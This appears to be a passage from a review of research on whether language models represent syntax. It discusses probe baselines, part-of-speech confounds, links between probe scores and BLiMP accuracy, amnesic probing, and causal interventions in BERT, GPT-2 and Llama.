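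A study could combine the two approaches by swapping the subject and object in a nonsense sentence. In "The blick snarms the frope" and "The frope snarms the blick", the made-up words have no familiar meaning and both nouns are the same part of speech, so word order would be the only simple cue left. However, language models are rarely trained on such sentences, which is one reason Papadimitriou and colleagues preferred to swap real nouns that had already occurred together.

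### Relations between entities of one kind

The 2026 Polar Probe study by Diego-Simón and colleagues avoids the POS confound by a different route. Its relations hold between people, objects or places that a text describes, and all the names in a description belong to the same kind. Whether a ball is left of a plane or below it, both words are nouns. The study covers five domains:

| Domain | Entities | Relations |
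|---|---|---|
| Spatial layouts | Objects, such as "ball" and "plane" | Left or right, above or below |
| Variable order | Single letters | Greater or less than |
| Thematic roles | Professions, such as "pilot" and "teacher" | Follows, helps |
| Metro maps | Landmarks, such as "mall" and "lake" | One stop before or after, on a given line |
| Family trees | First names | Mother, father, son, daughter, sibling |

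The descriptions also remove most word-order cues. The researchers listed the relations in random order and randomly chose between equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". The thematic-role sentences include passives such as "The farmer is helped by the teacher", where the person receiving help comes first, so the order of the nouns doesn't reveal their roles.

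Taking the vectors from the list of names at the end of each description removes the adjacency cue. It also means that a left-to-right model has processed every relation before it reaches the list, so its vector for each name can include them all.

For each domain, the researchers trained a Polar Probe on 30 structures, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation with the true structure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the probe reached about 0.8 for relation existence and 0.5 to 0.7 for relation type. Both scores stayed near zero with a randomly initialised model. A word-distance baseline also performed close to chance.

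One of their additional baselines is very close to a no-probe test. They left the activations unchanged and trained only the prototypes, one direction for each relation type. Scores for relation existence were then close to chance in every domain. Scores for relation type were high for spatial layouts and family trees but near chance in the other three domains.

Part of speech can't explain the two high scores, because all the entities in a domain are the same part of speech. For family trees, the obvious explanation is the gender cues in the names. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the trained probe's success in the early layers to these cues. Holding part of speech constant wasn't enough, because another property of the words predicted the labels.

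A researcher could remove this cue by using names that don't indicate gender or by merging "mother" and "father" into "parent". Using neutral names but keeping the original labels would make the test harder, because the model would have to get each person's gender from the description.

Spatial layouts are more interesting because the objects' names shouldn't help predict their positions. The researchers placed the objects on the grid at random, so "ball" is no more likely to be left of "plane" than to the right of it. If the randomisation worked as described, the high no-probe score suggests that the raw activations contain directions for spatial relations. This doesn't show that they also contain directions for syntax, because the 80% AUC there comes from sentences that still contain the part-of-speech cue.

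The trained probe could recover who follows or helps whom, but prototypes on unchanged activations scored near chance on these thematic roles. Information can be present in activations without much affecting untrained similarities, as in the tests of reversed agents and patients by Denning and colleagues.

The trained probes also depended on the words. The training descriptions used only 13 names per domain, which may be why the scores dropped so much on new names. A probe could have learned a map that suits the vectors of those 13 words and works less well for others, although it couldn't have succeeded on the original test structures just by memorising that "plane" is left of "ball", because the positions were new. A syntactic study that builds its test sentences from a short list of nouns could also end up with a probe that depends on those nouns, so it should keep some of them out of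 training.

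## When does a score above the baseline show that a model represents syntax?

Diego-Simón and colleagues took the no-probe AUC of 80% as a hint that raw activations already represent syntactic types. One could object that the score may reflect only part of speech, which isn't the kind of syntax the claim is about. Even if the activations do contain syntax, the language model may not use it to predict text.

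### Is part of speech a confound or a part of syntax?

Linguists state many rules of English in terms of categories. For example, a determiner combines with a noun, and many verbs take a noun phrase as their object. Universal Dependencies also builds categories into many of its labels. If the vector from determiner to noun points the same way in every sentence, the activations encode a true fact about English grammar, and it seems odd to call that a confound.

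The definition of representation in Diego-Simón and colleagues' 2024 Polar Probe study supports this view. They follow what they call the classic definition, on which a representation is linearly readable information. Why a direction separates two relations then doesn't matter, as long as a linear readout can use it. A no-probe AUC even has an advantage over a trained probe, because it uses no trained map that could have memorised the labels.

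The opposing case starts from the study's abstract, which claims that language models learn a geometry that "explicitly represents the main symbolic structures of linguistic theory". Those structures are trees, and a tree records which word depends on which. Diego-Simón and colleagues themselves criticise the Structural Probe because it can't tell "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Vectors that contain only word categories can't distinguish these sentences either.

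Vectors that encode only part of speech are also very poor at finding syntactic links. If all categories are equally far apart, the two determiners in "The cat chases the mouse" are at distance zero, and so are the two nouns. The minimum spanning tree must therefore include two wrong links, one between the determiners and one between the nouns. At most two of its four links can be right, and the average over all equally short trees is one correct link, a UUAS of 25%. The same vectors have an AUC of 0.90 for relation type on this sentence.

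Critics can also object that the definition is too broad. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of the random tags they assigned to words, so on this definition ELMo would represent categories that the researchers made up.

Much of the disagreement goes away once a study states exactly what it claims:

| Claim about the activations | What category vectors alone can achieve | Evidence that would support the claim |
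|---|---|---|
| They encode word categories | Everything | Accurate part-of-speech tagging, or clusters that match the tags |
| They encode the type of a given link | As much as the two tags reveal about the label | A score above the tags-only floor, such as telling noun subjects from noun objects |
| They encode which words are linked | Very little | Finding the right noun among several, including when another noun is closer |
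| They encode the whole tree | Almost nothing | Correct links, directions and labels where the tag sequence allows more than one tree |

Someone who says that raw activations represent "syntactic types" may mean either of the first two rows, and a critic who replies that the activations don't represent trees means the last row, so both can be right.

A language model might work out that "bear" is a noun in a particular sentence and use this to find the subject of the verb. The category is then a step in the model's own syntactic processing, but the model gets no credit for it when its score is compared with a tags-only floor. The best reply is that the floor shows how much of a score a simpler hypothesis already explains, and isn't a judgment of the model. A study that claims that a model represents more than categories has to explain the rest of the score. Measuring information doesn't settle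 whether the model deserves credit for the category, because its vectors can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence itself.

The other remaining disagreement is whether a model represents syntax just because a probe can read it from the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's accuracy is not evidence of whether the model uses the information. If "represents" implies use, even a probe that beats every baseline doesn't show that a model represents syntax.

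### Do models with better probe scores know more grammar?

If probes measure the syntax that language models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 process text from left to right (such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral), seven process it in both directions, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

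They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

For each model, Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on Penn Treebank sentences that an automatic parser had annotated:

- the Structural Probe;
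- an orthogonal version of it, which may only rotate the vectors and rescale their dimensions;
- a head-word probe, which picks each word's head and so also has to get the direction right.

Before training, they subtracted each word's layer-0 embedding from its contextual vector to reduce the influence of word meaning. This weakens lexical cues but doesn't remove them, because higher layers can add information about a word's category.

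A model with better vectors overall could score higher on both the probe and BLiMP, so Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on a task that doesn't require syntax. They took pairs of words with the same fine-grained part-of-speech tag and trained the probe to reproduce the distance between the two words in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Because the tags match, the probe can't succeed by telling parts of speech apart. To check the design, they collected ten varied sentences for each of 500 words. Each word's contextual vector differed between sentences, but the control probe's map removed almost all of that variation.

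Only the control probe is restricted to matching tags. The three syntactic probes can still score higher by using word categories and adjacency, and the study has no tags-only baseline for measuring how much this raises their scores.

The table shows how well each probe's score predicted accuracy on all of BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues trained the control probe twice, at the layers where the Structural Probe did best and at the layers where the head-word probe did best. A slope of 0.133 means a model whose probe score is 10 points higher tends to be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP.

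| Predictor | Slope | p-value | Variance explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −3.3% |
| Control, at the Structural Probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 3.2% |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 11.7% |

The adjustment penalises each extra predictor, so a useless one can have a negative value. No syntactic probe significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The only significant predictor was a control probe, and its effect was tiny.

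Agarwal and colleagues then looked at each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. The Structural Probe and its orthogonal version predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, such as matching "himself" with a male subject. No syntactic probe predicted accuracy on any other phenomenon, including subject–verb agreement. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well as the Structural Probe predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, so the researchers don't trust either result.

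Another reason for caution is that models rank very similarly from one BLiMP phenomenon to the next, as Graichen and colleagues found in their review. A probe that measured general syntactic ability should therefore predict accuracy on many phenomena, not just one.

The researchers also tested single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". In two difficult datasets on agreement and two on questions and similar constructions, they checked whether the Structural Probe found the critical link in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four datasets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models.

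This looks like chance, but the match rate also depends on how accurate the probe and the model are. If each is right on 60% of sentences and their errors are unrelated, they match on 52%. If the model is right on 90% and the probe on 50%, they match on at most 60%, which happens when the model is right wherever the probe is. The observed rates would be more informative next to the rate expected from the two accuracies alone.

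Comparisons within each model gave similar results. Only eight of the 67 datasets had five or more models, out of 32, with significantly higher UUAS on the sentences where they chose correctly.

### Replies to the negative result

With 32 models, a real relationship can easily go undetected. The Structural Probe's fit corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.57. This calculation treats the models as independent, but four are sizes of GPT-2 and four are sizes of Pythia, so the true uncertainty is larger. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the head-word probe's results varied too little to have any predictive power. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy, but not a moderate one.

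The treebank's trees may also lack the links that a grammar test needs. In "The plays have alarmed him", "have" agrees with "plays", but Universal Dependencies links "plays" to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues removed all sentences with this problem from the tests on single links, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement datasets. The regressions on whole trees still include the removed sentences.

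Even where the trees fit, UUAS counts every link equally. The sentence about the prints has six links, so a probe that attached the verb to "vase" instead of "prints" would still score 83% despite missing the only link that determines the verb's form. Several of the other links are easy to predict from word categories and adjacency, so differences in UUAS between models may have little to do with whether the probe attaches the verb correctly.

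The probe may also fail where the language model succeeds. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) found that a competing noun right next to the verb was enough to mislead syntactic probes, and "vase" is in that position.

BLiMP's probability test is also limited, because it can understate what a model's activations contain. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares the test with linear probes for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probability test did better overall, but on some datasets the probes did better in nearly all models.

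Models may use tree structure even if these replies are right. But most of the replies also imply that UUAS is a poor measure of how well a model handles syntax, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues conclude. Their study doesn't intervene on the activations, so it can't establish whether a model uses the structure a probe finds.

### Removing part of speech and relation labels from BERT

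A direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from the activations and see what happens to the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats this until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

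Deleting any directions may do damage, so the researchers also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. If deleting the learned directions does more damage than deleting the random ones, that suggests the model uses the property.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), using INLP and the two more precise methods named in the title. The table shows how often BERT's last layer identified a word that was visible in the input. The figures in brackets are for random deletion.

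| Method | Relation labels removed | 45 POS tags removed | 12 POS tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

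INLP's result for relation labels is hard to interpret because the method deletes so much. The original study removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors for the 41 labels. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training, INLP removed 820 directions, leaving nothing. Accuracy was 4.7% whether the directions were learned or random. In the repeated experiment, random deletion did more damage than INLP for both relation labels and the 45 tags, so the repeat provides no evidence that BERT uses either.

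Mean projection deletes only one direction per label, from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. Deleting that few directions at random did almost no harm, while removing relation labels lowered performance by about 15 points and removing the 45 tags lowered it by about 29. LEACE, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property, gave smaller losses in the same order. BERT's word predictions therefore depend on these directions.

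For part of speech, the deleted directions are differences between category means, which could also produce the no-probe AUC. BERT therefore uses these differences, at least in its last layer. The clearest effects are on function words. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions for the 12 tags and hid the word, accuracy at predicting it fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one case, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

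The result for relation labels is weaker evidence that BERT uses relations, because removing relation information may affect BERT by also removing part-of-speech information. Almost every word labelled det is a determiner, so the average representation of det words is close to that of determiners, and deleting one direction largely deletes the other. Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers can rely on any feature that correlates with the label, and they don't claim that relations matter more than part of speech.

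A second control in both studies doesn't solve this problem. The researchers added the correct labels back to the altered vectors and retrained the prediction layer to see whether accuracy recovered. With mean projection, accuracy rose to about 97% for relation labels. But a word's relation label reveals most of its part of speech, so accuracy would have recovered in the same way if BERT had needed only the part of speech.

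A more specific test would remove the differences between labels within each part of speech, such as between noun subjects and noun objects, and leave the mean for each part of speech unchanged. Even this test would concern only the type of relation, because the researchers removed the label on a word's link to its head, which doesn't specify which word is the head.

Removal can also show that a property has no detectable use, even when a probe can read it. A linear probe identified the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much removal harmed BERT's predictions.

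### Steering with the Polar Probe's directions

The 2026 Polar Probe study adds information instead of removing it. Diego-Simón and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a description of relations between entities and then a question such as "Which variable is immediately greater than *y*?" They changed the vector of the correct answer at one layer and measured the effect on that answer's probability.

The change follows the probe's prototype for the relation, $p_r$. The prototype belongs to the probe's smaller space, so the researchers first mapped it back with the pseudo-inverse $B^\dagger$, the closest thing to an inverse for a map that loses dimensions:

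$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s\, B^\dagger p_r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $s$ is +1 or −1. In the middle layers, the positive direction reliably raised the probability of the correct answer and the negative direction lowered it.

This is evidence that the model's answers depend on the directions the probe found. But a small push along almost any direction that affects an answer will have the opposite effect when reversed, so the reversal adds little to the finding that the positive direction consistently helped. To show that the relation is responsible, the study would also need to push along random vectors of the same length and along the prototypes of other relations. It could also push a wrong answer's vector, which should make that answer more likely.

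Part of speech is an unlikely explanation, because the entities in each description belong to one category. Other word properties are harder to exclude. In family trees, the direction for "mother of" may partly encode female gender. Adding it to "Amelia" could raise the probability of that answer without changing how the model represents the relations in this family. The probe's directions have almost no overlap with the layer-0 embeddings, which counts against a simple lexical explanation, although a middle layer could encode gender in a different direction from the input.

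The intervention also doesn't act on a single relation, because moving one word's vector changes its edge vectors with all the others.

Before intervening, Diego-Simón and colleagues compared probe errors with the model's answers on 500 structures. The correct answer tended to score lower when the probe made larger errors in relation type, but not when it made larger errors in relation existence. The evidence that the model uses the probed information is therefore stronger for type than for existence. All of this evidence concerns semantic relations, so it doesn't settle whether a language model uses the syntactic directions from the 2024 study.

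### Interventions on syntactic dependencies

Agarwal and colleagues recount that Tucker and colleagues (2021) changed contextual vectors to alter the syntactic information a probe had found. These interventions could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words each word takes information from. Earlier work had found four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. If GPT-2 relies on these heads to identify the subject, forcing them to attend to another noun should make the model treat that noun as the subject.

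The test used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", each with two possible next words. "Blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. The researchers calculated the probability $P$ of the word that fits the subject when GPT-2 has to choose between the two. They compared it with the same probability after "The flower is" and after "The bed is":

$$\sigma = \frac{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{bed}}}{P_{\text{flower}} - P_{\text{bed}}}$$

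A value of 1 means that GPT-2 responds as if only the flower were there, and 0 as if only the bed were. The average was 0.94 without intervention. Forcing the four heads to attend only to the second noun lowered it to 0.72, which still favours the real subject.

Both words are nouns, so a part-of-speech cue can't explain the change from 0.94 to 0.72, but word association could. Forcing a head to attend to "bed" adds information about beds to the verb's vector, which could make "made" more likely even if GPT-2 still represents the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen therefore repeated the intervention with random sets of four other heads, which should add similar associations.

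On the two-word measure, random heads had the larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, too many to conclude that the subject heads matter more. On a measure based on all possible next words, random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons, which is within the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also hold information about the subject elsewhere, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. A head can therefore track a syntactic relation closely without being necessary for the model's predictions.

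Stronger evidence that a model uses syntax comes from filler-gap dependencies. In "I know what he saw", for example, "what" is the object of "saw" but comes before it. A common method is distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations that, when changed, makes the model predict the continuation of a different sentence structure. Because the method is trained to produce that prediction, it might find a direction that changes the output without encoding syntax. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a control with random labels, which can expose this problem but isn't designed to isolate part of speech.

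A mechanism that works across constructions is better evidence of syntactic structure than a direction that works on a single template. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences in which the gap is in one of two verb phrases joined by "and". People find "I know what he looked down and saw" much more acceptable than "I know what he hates art and loves", and language models showed the same pattern. Interventions indicated that the models process both kinds of sentence with the mechanism they use for ordinary filler-gap sentences, but block it to different degrees.

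The words still matter, though. Boguraev and Mahowald found that the models represent "and" differently in the two kinds of sentence, although its part of speech is the same, and the degree of blocking depends on the verbs. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related "lexical boost" in earlier experiments. Interventions between two sentences had stronger effects when the subjects were both animate or both inanimate. If the directions encoded only the dependency, animacy should have made no difference.
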